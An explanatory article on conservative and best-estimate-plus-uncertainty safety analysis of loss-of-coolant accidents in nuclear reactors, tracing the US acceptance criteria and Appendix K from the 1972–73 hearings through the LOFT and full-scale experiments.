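# Conservative and best-estimate-plus-uncertainty safety analysis in nuclear engineering

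## The accident, the calculation and the meaning of margin

Nuclear safety analysis calculates what would happen inside a reactor during an accident. A regulator compares the result with fixed limits before allowing the plant to run. There are two main kinds of analysis. In a conservative analysis, engineers make deliberately pessimistic assumptions to cover whatever they do not know exactly. In a best-estimate-plus-uncertainty (BEPU) analysis, they try to predict what would really happen and then add an allowance for how far off the prediction could be. US rules prescribed conservative analysis in 1974 and have also allowed BEPU analysis since 1988.

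The main accident in these analyses is the loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), a pipe break that drains cooling water from the reactor. The US rule, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (eCFR), covers any break that loses water faster than the normal supply can replace it, up to and including a complete break of the largest pipe in the system, with water discharging from both ends.

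### A large break, second by second

The pressurized water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, holds its cooling water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps it liquid at up to 320 °C. The fuel is uranium oxide pellets stacked inside thin zirconium-alloy tubes, called the cladding. Thermopedia, an online encyclopedia of heat transfer, describes what happens after a full break in a cooling circuit containing some 250 tonnes of water.

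The first phase is blowdown. In less than a second, the pressure drops to the point where the hottest water starts to boil. From then on, how quickly it falls depends on how fast steam and water can escape through the break. After about 25 seconds, the pressure inside the circuit matches that of the surrounding containment building. About 70% of the water would still be liquid at that point, enough to cover the core if it stayed in the circuit. In the worst case, water flashes to steam all round the circuit and the steam sweeps the liquid out through the break.

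The nuclear chain reaction stops almost at once, yet the cladding heats up quickly. During operation the fuel pellets are much hotter than the cladding around them, and when the water is lost, this stored heat spreads outward within a few seconds. Decay heat from the radioactive fission products then continues to warm the cladding. With no cooling at all, it would raise the cladding temperature by a few tens of degrees per second, enough to reach 1200 °C before blowdown ended. The irregular flow of steam and leftover water through the core prevents this. The flow reverses within a fraction of a second of the break, turns forward again as the coolant pumps coast down, and later reverses once more. Even in the hottest regions, which stay dry, it removes about half of the heat.

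The emergency core cooling system (ECCS) uses pumps and tanks to refill the vessel with water. The tanks need no power because they empty into the circuit once its pressure falls below theirs. They start before blowdown ends, so some of their water flows around the outside of the core and straight out of the break. According to Thermopedia, the bottom of the vessel takes about ten seconds to fill after blowdown, while the rods above continue to heat up in steam.

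Reflood begins when the water reaches the rods. Much of the cladding is by now too hot for liquid to touch, so a quench front, the line below which the metal is wet again, moves slowly up each rod behind the rising water. After another 10 to 20 seconds, a quarter of the core is under water. The tanks then run dry, and the pumps alone raise the water level at a few centimeters per second. Steam has to leave through the rest of the circuit, and the pressure needed to push it through holds back the incoming water, an effect called steam binding. The highest temperatures occur near the top of the core, where they keep rising until droplets in the steam cool the metal ahead of the front.

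The accident ends when the last hot section quenches, about 150 to 300 seconds after the break. No operator could act in that time, so the whole response is automatic.

Zirconium also reacts with steam, Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂, releasing heat and hydrogen. This source of heat matters most at high temperature, because the reaction runs faster as the metal gets hotter and past some temperature can sustain itself.

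### Why the case rests on computer codes

No one will cut the main pipe of a working power station as a test, because doing so could wreck the plant and would cover only one break, in one place, with fuel of one age. The US rule requires calculations for enough break sizes and locations to capture the most severe case.

Engineers therefore rely on computer codes that they have checked against smaller experiments. D'Auria and Galassi's *Best Estimate Plus Uncertainty Approach in Nuclear Reactor Safety and Licensing* (2019) reports a few thousand tests on scaled versions of a whole cooling system, some with around a thousand measured quantities, and tens of thousands of tests on single processes. Engineers have used these tests to check about a dozen independent codes, spending hundreds of person-years on each.

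Applying test rig results to a reactor still requires judgment. For instance, a small rig has more metal wall per liter of water than a reactor, so its walls give proportionally more heat to the water. D'Auria and Galassi trace the need for BEPU to incomplete knowledge of turbulence and of mixed steam and water flow, and they regard some error in any prediction as unavoidable. The code's user also has to supply figures for the pressure lost where a channel suddenly widens or narrows, and these can change the result enormously. This is why a regulator approves an "evaluation model", meaning the codes together with their inputs, assumptions and procedures.

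### The five acceptance criteria

The calculated accident must satisfy five acceptance criteria, which the eCFR text sets out in section 50.46 of title 10:

1. The peak cladding temperature (PCT), the highest temperature the cladding reaches anywhere, must not exceed 2200 °F (1204 °C).
2. Oxidation must nowhere consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness. The analyst counts all the oxygen the metal has absorbed as if it had turned into zirconium dioxide, and includes the inner surface if the tube bursts.
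3. The hydrogen produced must not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
4. The core must keep a shape that water can still cool.
5. After the emergency system has done its first work, the core temperature must stay acceptably low, with decay heat removed for as long as the radioactivity requires.

The temperature and oxidation limits work together because both peak temperature and time spent hot can ruin cladding. Oxidized zirconium turns brittle. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule of July 2026, that widespread brittle failure could shatter the tubes, release much of the fuel and destroy the arrangement that lets water through. The oxidation rule does, however, provide for individual bursts.

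The same proposal would add section 50.46a as an optional alternative to the present criteria. The section was not yet in force on 22 October 2026, and the agency's timetable in *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) gave 23 November as the target for publishing the final version. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that a different rule, completed on 22 October, was the first major reactor change completed under the same presidential order.

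### Pessimism or a stated uncertainty

Analysts can show that a US plant meets the criteria with either an evaluation model or a realistic model. An evaluation model must follow Appendix K of the rules, which lists the pessimistic features the model must include. With a realistic model, analysts must compare the code's results with experiments, estimate the uncertainty of the calculated result and show a "high level of probability" that the plant stays within the criteria. The NRC accepts a probability of 95%.

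Pessimistic assumptions make an analysis simpler. If every assumption errs on the safe side, and the assumptions do not interfere with one another, analysts do not need to work out how wrong each one is. But they then do not know how pessimistic the total is. The UK nuclear industry's Safety Case Forum, in *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), gives the example of a worker's radiation dose that is 60 millisieverts in a conservative assessment and 15 in a best estimate. Where a result is a product of several factors, the pessimism multiplies, so three factors that are each ten times too high make the result a thousand times too high. The forum warns that such pessimism can hide the safety problems that matter and lead to extra maintenance work that itself exposes workers to radiation.

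BEPU retains some pessimism. In the 2019 safety guide of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body, it combines a best-estimate code with conservative assumptions about which safety equipment works. *Large Break LOCA Analysis/Result* (Todreas, 2006) lists typical assumptions: one additional component, such as a pump, fails, and operators take no corrective action for ten minutes. BEPU therefore usually gives a realistic estimate of the plant's response to a deliberately pessimistic accident scenario.

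The 95th percentile is the value that 95% of the possible results do not exceed. These results all assume that the break has already happened, so the other 5% is not the yearly chance of core damage. Nor is it the chance of core damage after a break, because a result can exceed the 95th percentile and still be well below the limit.

An analyst with a limited number of code runs cannot know the percentile exactly, and confidence describes how reliably the method deals with that. Let T be the reported temperature and p(T) the share of all possible results at or below it. A 95/95 tolerance limit satisfies

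Pr[p(T) ≥ 0.95] ≥ 0.95,

where the outer probability refers to the luck of the draw in choosing the runs. If many analysts each drew a fresh random sample and applied the same method, at least 95% of them would report a temperature at or above the true 95th percentile. The simplest version needs 59 runs.

### Which margin?

Engineers use "margin" for several different distances. The IAEA's *Safety margins of operating reactors* (2003) defines the safety margin as the distance between the value at which something fails and the actual value in the plant. Neither value is known precisely, so in practice people use the distance between the acceptance criterion and the calculated result. The IAEA notes that using up this second margin does not necessarily mean that anything fails.

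The criterion is deliberately set below the failure point, and the OECD describes it as conservative enough to make the probability of failure effectively negligible. The size of the gap is harder to state, partly because sources give different temperatures. Lecture slides in Imperial College London's *Loss of coolant accident (LOCA) phenomena* give a cladding temperature of about 350 °C in normal operation, with swelling or leaking from about 800 °C. According to the slides, the steam reaction can produce more heat than radioactive decay at 1450 to 1500 °C, and the fuel melts at about 2700 °C. Thermopedia, by contrast, puts the start of runaway oxidation just beyond 1200 °C. The failure point also depends on what counts as failure. A burst tube has failed as a container, but the IAEA's example of a true safety limit for fuel rods is the loss of a coolable shape.

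The term "best estimate" is ambiguous. The Safety Case Forum points out that it can mean the average, the middle value or the most frequent value, and recommends the average.

An example shows how far apart these points can lie. Every number in it is invented except the criterion. Suppose the owner of a plant wants to raise its power by 10%, and each extra percent adds 12 °C to the cladding temperature.

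| Point on the temperature scale | Original power | 10% more power |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome (average) | 800 °C | 920 °C |
| 95th percentile of outcomes | 950 °C | 1070 °C |
| Value reported by a BEPU analysis (95/95) | 980 °C | 1100 °C |
| Value reported by a conservative analysis | 1120 °C | 1240 °C |
| Acceptance criterion | 1204 °C | 1204 °C |
| Real failure point | 1350 °C | 1350 °C |

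At the original power, the conservative analysis leaves 84 °C between its result and the criterion, and the BEPU analysis leaves 224 °C. The plant is the same in both cases, so the expected outcome is still 550 °C from real failure. The choice of method starts to matter physically when the owner asks for more power. The conservative result would then exceed the criterion by 36 °C, and the regulator would refuse. The BEPU result would pass with 104 °C to spare, the regulator would agree, and the distance from expected outcome to failure would shrink to 430 °C. That may be perfectly acceptable, since 430 °C is still a large margin, but the change of method made the reduction possible.

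A best-estimate-plus-uncertainty analysis also depends on the code being right. Analysts can explore input uncertainty, such as uncertainty in the decay heat or the power of the hottest rod, by varying the inputs from run to run and seeing how much the result changes. This doesn't reveal model-form error, which comes from the equations or from physics that the code leaves out, because every run shares it. Similarly, the Safety Case Forum says that assumptions about how an accident unfolds can matter more than the statistical uncertainties.

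Suppose that the code in the example lacks a process that makes the real cladding 150 °C hotter. At the original power, the true 95th percentile is 1100 °C, so the BEPU value of 980 °C is too low. The conservative value of 1120 °C is still high enough, but only by luck, because nobody chose its assumptions with the missing process in mind. After the power increase, the true 95th percentile is 1220 °C, which is above the criterion, but the BEPU analysis gives 1100 °C. More runs would not help, because each would leave out the same 150 °C. To find the error, engineers would need an experiment in which the missing process occurs, or someone who suspects that it exists.

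## 1966–1974: the cooling hearings and the prescribed worst-case model

In 1970 and 1971, engineers at a federal test station in Idaho found a missing process of this kind, which concerned whether emergency water would reach the core at all. The resulting dispute lasted until the end of 1973 and produced the 2200 °F limit, the 17% limit and Appendix K.

### Larger reactors and the Semiscale tests

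The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed US reactors until the NRC took over in 1975, based its early decisions on experience with small plants. According to *Historical perspectives of BEPU research in US*, that experience did not apply to the larger reactors that followed. Their cores held tons of fuel, according to a history by the Idaho National Laboratory, and if emergency cooling failed, decay heat could melt the fuel, which might then sink into the ground. Steam pressure might also burst the containment building and release fission products into the wind. The AEC could therefore no longer rely on containment if a core melted, and had to ask whether emergency cooling would prevent the melting.

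In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that the core had to stay in place and essentially intact (Hache and Chung, *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria*, 2001). The present coolable-geometry criterion goes back to that conclusion.

Semiscale was a small simulator that engineers in Idaho built to check computer models of loss-of-coolant accidents. They heated a nine-inch core electrically, let the water escape and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure held back the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core. Idaho National Laboratory's *1968 Semiscale Blowdown Tests* reports that engineers then lowered the assumed safety margins.

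The tests showed that analysts had no good basis for assuming that emergency cooling water would reach the core. The rig was too unlike a power reactor for the tests to show that a real plant's emergency cooling would fail.

On 29 June 1971 the AEC issued interim criteria that took effect immediately and limited cladding temperature to 2300 °F (1260 °C). Its reasons, quoted in a later court decision, included new information from the Semiscale tests.

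### The hearing of 1972–73

The AEC opened a public hearing on the interim criteria in January 1972. The hearing lasted 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, according to the Federal Register. The main parties were the AEC's regulatory staff, four reactor manufacturers, a group of electric utilities and the Consolidated National Intervenors (CNI), a coalition of about 60 critics, both organizations and individuals. CNI had more than 50 of the first 122 days to question other parties' witnesses, according to the AEC's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973).

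Some of the doubts came from the AEC's own experts. The staff called five witnesses from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and seven from Aerojet Nuclear, the contractor in Idaho. Some of these witnesses at first disagreed with the staff's technical views, and two staff members largely rejected the staff's original position. According to minutes in the NRC's archive, a Dr. Rosen of the AEC said that the more people learned about emergency cooling, the worse things appeared.

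CNI also sent 86 written questions to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that reviewed reactor safety for the AEC. The committee answered 17 of them under oath, after the hearing board had ruled out most of the rest. In its answers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1972) denied that the approved models always overestimated cladding temperature. It said that nobody had meaningfully measured their conservatism, and it knew of no analysis that had established confidence limits. Its list of items not yet proven conservative included decay heat, break flow, and heat stored in the fuel. The committee still believed that careful use of the criteria would let reactors run without undue risk.

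Those answers concerned the interim models, and the final rule dealt with several of the complaints. For example, the committee had agreed that a fixed factor of 0.8 for the flow through the hottest part of the core was arbitrary, and the final rule replaced it with a calculation. The rule also added an oxidation limit and required analysts to account for swollen or burst cladding. The commissioners issued their 140-page opinion on 28 December 1973 and published the rule a week later.

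### Where 2200 °F and 17% came from

Both limits are based mainly on experiments by D. O. Hobson at Oak Ridge, which Hache and Chung reconstruct from the hearing record. When zirconium alloy reacts with very hot steam, it develops a brittle layer of oxide and, beneath that, a brittle layer of metal full of dissolved oxygen. Only the remaining metal, called the prior-beta layer, can still bend and carry a load.

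Hobson oxidized tubes in steam, quenched them in water and cut them into short rings. He squeezed some rings slowly, by up to 3.8 mm, and crushed others with a sudden blow. He fitted the broken pieces back together to judge how brittle each ring had been. Oak Ridge researchers proposed that cladding should keep some ductility at 135 °C, the boiling point of the water during reflood. In the slow tests, rings met this criterion only if the brittle layers took up no more than 44% of the original wall.

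The staff replaced this measure with one that was easier to calculate, the share of the wall that would have turned to oxide. A limit of 17% was slightly stricter than the 44% rule and agreed fairly well with six earlier quenching tests. Two specimens broke, at about 19% and 30% oxidation, and four survived, one at about 21%.

The 17% limit is valid only with the Baker-Just equation, which the staff used to calculate oxidation. That equation tends to overestimate oxidation, so a ring calculated to be 17% oxidized had actually oxidized less. Hache and Chung point out that a more accurate equation would have produced a limit below 17%. An analyst who switches to an accurate equation but keeps the 17% limit therefore allows more actual oxidation than the tests supported.

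The 2200 °F temperature limit was based on six specimens that had spent only two minutes at 2400 °F (1315 °C). All six broke without bending, although more than 65% of the wall was still prior-beta metal. Even the prior-beta layer turns brittle when it contains more than about 0.7% oxygen by weight. Because hotter metal can dissolve more oxygen, the layer can reach that level at 2400 °F but not at 2200 °F. Runaway oxidation was a secondary reason for the limit and would by itself have justified a slightly higher one.

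The commissioners thought cladding was most likely to survive the accident in one piece if it could still bend. In other tests, oxidized tubes had survived sudden cooling. The commissioners found these results reassuring but would not base licenses on them, because nobody knew in enough detail what forces would act on the rods in a real accident.

The staff believed 2200 °F was several hundred degrees lower than necessary, since test bundles had reached 2900 °F (1593 °C) and stayed coolable. This is consistent with Hobson's results, because a bundle can contain brittle tubes and still let water through. A more serious weakness is that the limits came from tests on cladding that had never been in a reactor, as the NRC later acknowledged. Used cladding turned out to behave worse.

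### The main features of Appendix K

Appendix K requires realistic models for some phenomena, such as friction in the pipes. Most of its deliberate pessimism comes from the features below. The estimates of their effects are the AEC's, from 1973 and early 1974.

The calculation starts with the reactor at 102% of its licensed power, because the instruments that measure power may read low. eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50* now allows a lower figure if the plant can justify it. The analyst must also give the hottest part of the core the highest local power that the license allows. Both assumptions put more heat into the fuel, though the effect of the second varies because many reactors never contain a rod that hot. The hottest rod is also a poor guide to the rest of the core. In one manufacturer's example, it reached about 2200 °F (1204 °C), but almost 80% of the rods never exceeded 1900 °F (1038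 °C).

Under the prescribed model, analysts multiply the decay heat given in a 1971 draft industry standard by 1.2. The staff estimated the real uncertainty at about 15% but adopted the standard's own allowance of 20%. CNI argued that 20% was too little. Fission products absorb neutrons while the reactor runs, which can increase the heat they produce later, and CNI took a figure of 30% for this increase from T. R. England's doctoral thesis. The staff replied that England had assumed unrealistically long use of the fuel, and that a newer study had found a difference of only a few percent for practical reactors.

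The rule also treats the reactor as having run forever, so that fission products have built up as far as they can. Compared with 10,000 hours of operation, this adds about 2% to the decay heat 100 seconds after shutdown and about 4% after 1,000 seconds. The AEC estimated that assuming endless operation at 102% power was pessimistic by 5 to 15%, on top of the factor of 1.2.

**Oxidation.** Oxygen has to pass through the layers that have already formed, so the reaction slows as they thicken. If w is the oxygen absorbed per unit area and t is time, then

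dw/dt = k/w, which at constant temperature gives w = √(2kt).

The rate constant for the reaction between zirconium and steam, k, rises steeply with temperature, and measurements of it varied widely. Appendix K uses the values that Baker and Just published in 1962. These fit the data well near 2000 °F (1093 °C), but at 2300 °F they are about twice the measured average. Total oxidation is proportional to the square root of k, so the calculated total is about 40% too high at that temperature. The staff calculated that the equation covered roughly 80% of possible measurements, which made it less strict than a 95/95 limit. Analysts must also assume that steam never runs short and that the inside of a burst tube oxidizes for at least 1.5 inches on either side of the opening.

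No one could predict exactly how fast a boiling mixture would leave a broken pipe (the break flow), so the rule prescribes a model that F. J. Moody published in 1965. The model overestimates the flow when steam makes up more than about 2% of the mixture by mass and underestimates it when there is less steam, so the rule applies it only after boiling has begun at the break. Faster flow is not always worse for the cladding, because the moving fluid also cools the core. Analysts must therefore repeat the calculation with at least three multipliers on the break area, from 0.6 to 1.0. If the cladding temperature is still rising as the multiplier falls to 0.6, they must try lower values until they find the maximum. The conservatism comes from this search as much as from Moody's model, and the number of degrees it adds varies from plant to plant.

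The bypass rule is the feature of Appendix K closest to the Semiscale result. Nobody knew how much emergency water would be lost if a pipe feeding the reactor vessel broke. Appendix K requires analysts to leave all injected water out of the calculation until the steam can no longer carry it away, and to justify their choice of that moment with analysis and experiments. The core therefore refills later in the calculation than it would in reality. The staff thought that some of the water would probably stay in the vessel, but did not estimate how much.

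While a fuel rod is wet, bubbles form on its surface and remove heat efficiently. If the heat flow becomes too great, a film of steam covers the metal and cooling drops sharply. Real rods might become wet again for short periods during blowdown, but the timing was poorly understood. The analyst must therefore assume that once the film has formed at any point on a rod, efficient boiling does not return there until reflood. One manufacturer proposed an exception for dry periods shorter than 3 milliseconds and another for those shorter than 50 milliseconds, but the staff refused both.

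The AEC estimated that its treatment of cooling during blowdown made the calculated fuel temperature several hundred degrees Fahrenheit too high, and that most of this excess would carry through to the peak cladding temperature. This was by far its largest estimate for any feature, but the same part of the calculation contained the most doubtful formulas. Many came from experiments under steady conditions, whereas conditions in blowdown change within fractions of a second. The staff argued that such formulas predict dryout of the rod too early, which is conservative. L. J. Ybarrondo, one of the staff's consultants, argued that this was not necessarily so, and the safeguards committee agreed. Another formula, for cooling through the steam film, had the staff's approval in 1973 but can overstate the cooling. Models approved after October 1988 may not use it under conditions where it does so.

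Because nobody can know which pump, valve or generator will fail in an accident, analysts must assume the single failure that does the most damage, which reduces or delays the flow of water to the core. The staff also assumed that the plant would lose outside power. The size of the effect depends on how much spare equipment a plant has.

### Why the total has no probability

The staff told the hearing that the total conservatism does not equal the sum of these individual allowances. CNI had asked whether changing the inputs within their uncertainties could turn a passing result into a failing one. The staff's witnesses said they could not answer, because uncertainty has to be measured from a realistic calculation and the approved models were already pessimistic.

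An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose that seven uncertain inputs each raise the cladding temperature, and that an analyst sets every one at its 80th percentile. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all seven true values are at or below the chosen ones is

0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21.

The calculated temperature is therefore high enough in at least 21% of cases. The real share is usually much larger, because a high value of one input can be offset by a low value of another. If the inputs follow normal distributions and have equal effects that add up, the share is 98.7%. If all seven rise and fall together, it is only 80%, so the protection that the same seven assumptions give depends on how the inputs are related.

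Appendix K is harder to assess than this example. It requires the analyst to discard all the bypass water, and nobody had the data to say which percentile that assumption represents. The analyst also has to search for the worst value of the break flow, which is not known in advance. The rule combines conditions that cannot occur together, such as the highest stored heat and the highest decay heat. Two plants with the same calculated temperature may therefore have different real margins. The safeguards committee accepted that the interim criteria had probably led to such differences, but did not think every plant needed the same degree of conservatism.

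### The arguments for and against prescription

The AEC staff argued that licensing requires only a calculation whose outcome is worse than that of the real accident, not an accurate prediction. A statistical analysis would have needed a realistic model and a probability for each kind of accident, and work on both was at an early stage. The safeguards committee had also asked the AEC to explicitly require conservative values for the key inputs.

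Prescription was also easier to enforce. A reviewer can quickly check whether an applicant has multiplied the decay heat by 1.2, but to check the applicant's own estimate of its uncertainty, the reviewer has to go through the evidence behind it. The staff also wanted complete listings of the computer programs to confirm that applicants were using the versions it had approved. Owners of operating plants had six months to recalculate, unless they obtained an extension, and then had to run their reactors within the limits implied by the new results. According to an NRC order, for example, the owner of a plant in South Carolina submitted new calculations and matching operating limits in October 1974.

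The manufacturers thought parts of the rule were too strict. Three of them wanted a more realistic oxidation equation, and Westinghouse argued that analysts could ignore bulges in the cladding. The staff answered that there was not enough evidence for either change.

CNI thought the rule was not strict enough. It said that no one had tested heat transfer in conditions typical of a large reactor, which the staff disputed, and objected that the hearing board had excluded the causes and likelihood of pipe breaks. CNI was right that nobody had quantified the conservatism, as the safeguards committee's answers confirm, but that did not make the plants unsafe. Several parties had run more realistic calculations, and all of them gave significantly lower cladding temperatures. These calculations were not conclusive, though, because they relied on the same incomplete knowledge of blowdown and bypass.

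The critics also went to court. Environmental Law Reporter's *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants* (1973) describes a suit in which the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the group Friends of the Earth accused the AEC of abusing its discretion by licensing twenty plants under the interim criteria. Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. NRC* (1975) reports that in May 1975 a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut the plants down or reduce their power. The court held only that the refusal was not arbitrary, which did not establish that the cooling systems would work.

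In a November 1974 letter, the safeguards committee discussed a planned computer code that could use realistic inputs as well as conservative ones (NRC, 1974). Comparing the two results would give a better measure of the safety margins, and the committee called for special effort on the realistic methods.

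## 1974–1988: experiments measure the margin hidden in Appendix K

Over the next decade, researchers developed the realistic methods that the safeguards committee had asked for and tested them against experiments. The NRC spent more than $700 million on this work, and the US Department of Energy, industry and foreign researchers together spent about the same amount. These figures come from a draft staff paper accompanying Warren Minners's *Proposed Revision to the ECCS Rule and Draft Regulatory Guide* (1985). The research showed that Appendix K calculations gave cladding temperatures hundreds of degrees above those likely in a real accident. In 1988 the NRC changed the rule to let plant owners use that knowledge.

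### The LOFT reactor

The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho was a working 50-megawatt reactor that engineers could drain on purpose. It had 1,300 fuel rods, compared with about 39,000 in a large power station, and its core was less than half the usual height, but the hottest part of a rod could produce as much heat per meter as in a commercial reactor. *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) describes six tests in which operators ran the reactor at power and then opened fast valves to imitate a large pipe break.

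The first of these tests, run at half power in December 1978, surprised its planners. The cladding heated up as predicted, but after about five seconds water began to wet the rods again, and soon the whole core had cooled. The same thing happened in May 1979 in test L2-3, which reproduced the power density and pressure of a commercial plant. The hottest cladding reached 641 °C after five seconds, and the core was wet again by eight seconds.

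The cause was the changing flow through the break. At first, relatively cool liquid poured out quickly. After about three seconds, hotter water reached the break and started to boil, which slowed the outflow. The pumps in the undamaged part of the circuit were still running, and for a short time they pushed more water into the reactor vessel than escaped through the break. The extra water rose through the core and cooled the rods. Appendix K does not let analysts count this cooling, because it bars credit for rewetting before reflood.

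Several groups calculated the L2-3 test with their own codes. The table gives some of their results, from Reeder's *Quick-Look Report on LOFT Nuclear Experiment L2-3* (1979), and the prediction for the later test L2-5, from Modro and colleagues. RELAP and TRAC are families of US accident codes.

| Test | Code | Calculated peak | Measured peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-3 | RELAP4/MOD6 | about 741 °C | 641 °C |
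| L2-3 | TRAC-P1A | about 691 °C | 641 °C |
| L2-3 | TRAC-P1A with a different heat-transfer formula | about 636 °C | 641 °C |
| L2-5 | RELAP5/MOD1 | 809 °C | 804 °C |

Only the modified version of TRAC predicted the early rewetting in L2-3. Most of the other codes gave results that were too pessimistic, even though their users were aiming for realism.

Tests in other facilities confirmed that the rewetting in LOFT was real and not an effect of its instruments. But engineers had attached LOFT's thermometers to the outside of the cladding, where they acted as small cooling fins. Modro and colleagues report that the thermometers lowered the measured peak temperatures and that the size of the correction was still unsettled. *Analysis of LOFT loss-of-coolant experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* concludes from calculations that the same rewetting was likely in full-size plants.

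Test L2-5, in June 1982, was meant to prevent early rewetting. Operators switched off the pumps within a second of the break, having disconnected the flywheels that normally keep them turning. They also delayed the pumped emergency water, which began to arrive after 24 seconds. Early rewetting did not occur, and the cladding reached 804 °C, about 400 °C below the limit. According to early results published by the NRC, this sequence of events was highly improbable, and no fuel rod burst.

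The code's predicted peak temperature for L2-5 was only 5 °C too high, but the code put the peak much too early and missed a period in which water cooled the upper part of the core from above. Errors in opposite directions can produce the right maximum, so one matching temperature is weak evidence that a code is correct.

Comparing the two tests also gives a rough estimate of how much early rewetting lowered the peak cladding temperature. Local power was almost the same in both, and the peak was 163 °C higher in L2-5, which had no early rewetting. The delayed emergency water in L2-5 may account for some of that difference, but the cladding was already about 136 °C above the L2-3 peak before the delay could have had much effect.

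### Full-scale tests of water bypass

Semiscale had raised the question of whether steam would sweep the emergency water out of the break. In LOFT, only a small part of the water escaped that way. But LOFT was still far smaller than a power station, and the behavior of steam and water depends strongly on the width of the space they share. Water enters the vessel through a ring-shaped gap around the core. Rising steam can hold back nearly all of the water in a narrow gap, but in a wide one the steam can rise near the broken pipe while water falls on the far side.

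Germany, Japan and the United States studied this at larger scale in the joint 2D/3D program. According to Germany's reactor safety organization (GRS, 2021), Germany built the Upper Plenum Test Facility and Japan built large facilities for studying the core. The United States supplied advanced instruments and checked its TRAC code against the results. The German facility reproduced a reactor vessel's upper part, ring-shaped gap and pipe connections at full size.

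By 1985 the NRC staff had attributed the Semiscale result to the rig's extremely small size and the timing of the water injection. The first full-scale bypass test then showed more margin than the small rigs had suggested. In later work, the NRC used the full-scale data to estimate the error in its calculations and noted that an estimate from small rigs would have been conservative. The full results came too late for the rule change. The partners' joint summary, Damerell and Simons's *Reactor Safety Issues Resolved by the 2D/3D Program*, appeared in 1993.

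### Decay heat, swelling and oxidation

Better measurements also reduced the uncertainty in decay heat. In a 1985 draft, the staff estimated that the Appendix K value was more than 20% too high early in the accident. According to the NRC, a simplified calculation in a 1979 industry standard had a standard deviation of 4%. Two standard deviations, or 8%, would be less than half of the 20% allowance in Appendix K.

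NRC's *Item C-5*, the agency's record of how it settled the issue, states that the staff accepted the 1979 standard as technically sound. Plant owners could use the standard to relax pessimistic assumptions that they or the manufacturers had added, but they had to keep the factor of 1.2, which was part of the rule.

Reflood experiments partly supported Westinghouse's 1973 argument that analysts could ignore bulges in the cladding, because the narrowed channels between swollen rods did not make cooling worse. But many cooling experiments used electric heaters instead of fuel, so they could not show broken pellets slumping into a bulge. The NRC later weighed that problem against the same general margin.

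LOFT also showed that real fuel rods tended to cool better than heaters. Tests for boiling water reactors, the other common US type, also gave temperatures well below those of licensing calculations. But the draft paper with Minners's memo calls the model for flow through the break inadequate, and reports that one required or accepted model was not conservative.

Researchers also re-examined the reaction between zirconium and steam. Its importance depends on the other assumptions in the calculation, because the prescribed equation can add a lot of heat if the calculated temperature reaches 1200 °C but hardly any if it peaks at 700 °C.

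### One plant calculated twice

The most direct way to measure conservatism is to calculate the same accident twice, once with licensing assumptions and once with realistic ones. Combustion Engineering, a reactor manufacturer, did this for its System 80 design. Kessler and Fader (1977) set the highest local power in the core so that the Appendix K model gave a peak cladding temperature of about 2200 °F (1204 °C). At the same local power, their "best-judgment" calculation gave a peak of about 1220 °F (660 °C), which is 980 °F (544 °C) lower. They concluded that cladding at such temperatures would neither burst nor oxidize significantly.

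Kessler and Fader's realistic calculation changed the accident as well as the physics. It dropped the assumption of a complete pipe break and removed the 20% allowance on decay heat. It also assumed that all the emergency equipment worked and that the main pumps drew power from the slowing turbine during blowdown. Part of the 980 °F difference therefore comes from assuming a milder accident. Kessler and Fader used modified licensing codes and gave no statistical confidence for the result.

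A later study for the NRC applied TRAC to a Westinghouse design with realistic starting conditions and also found that the licensing analysis was highly conservative. The staff's best illustration was LOFT, where measured temperatures were more than 600 °F (333 °C) below Appendix K calculations.

| Assumption or comparison | What research found | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rods stay dry until reflood | Early rewetting in L2-3 but not in L2-5 | About 163 °C (293 °F) in LOFT, including any effect of delayed water |
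| Decay heat | Prescribed value too high early in the accident | More than 20% of the heat |
| Emergency water lost through the break | Full-scale test showed more margin than small rigs | Less water lost; no single temperature value |
| Swollen cladding blocks the flow | Blockage did not worsen cooling during reflood | No cooling penalty found |
| Highest local power, System 80 | Lower power that still allowed full output but limited flexibility | A further 100 °F (56 °C) |
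| All Appendix K assumptions, LOFT | Measured temperatures below calculated ones | More than 600 °F (333 °C) |
| All changes in the System 80 study | Realistic physics and a milder accident | 980 °F (544 °C) |

The rows cannot be added up because they come from different reactors and some overlap. Even for a single plant, the number of degrees attributed to each assumption depends on the order in which an analyst corrects the assumptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst corrects the decay heat first and the peak cladding temperature falls by 300 °F. The cladding is now too cool to oxidize much, so correcting the oxidation equation lowers the peak by only another 20 °F. In the opposite order, the oxidation correction might lower it by 100 °F and the decay heat correction by 220 °F, for the same total of 320 °F.

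The NRC gathered the evidence in its *Compendium of ECCS research for realistic LOCA analysis*, which has 736 references and covers the experiments, the realistic codes and the effect of the findings on regulation.

### How pessimism affected design and operation

To keep the calculated temperature below 2200 °F, owners had to limit the power of the hottest fuel, which could restrict total output or how they used the fuel. Westinghouse told the NRC that loss-of-coolant calculations limited most of its 47 operating plants.

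The limit on local power could also increase the risk of pressurized thermal shock, in which cold water suddenly cools the steel reactor vessel while it is under pressure. The steel may then crack, because neutrons from the core gradually make it brittle. Designers can protect the vessel wall by producing less power at the edge of the core and more in the middle, but the limit, which came from conservative assumptions about a different accident, made this harder.

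Pessimistic models were also a poor guide to equipment and procedures, because an engineer who wants to know whether a pump or operator action helps needs a model that responds as the plant would. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which began with a small loss of coolant, the NRC asked the industry for more realistic models of small breaks. Small breaks are more likely than large ones, but there had been less reason to study them because they seldom set the limits in licensing calculations.

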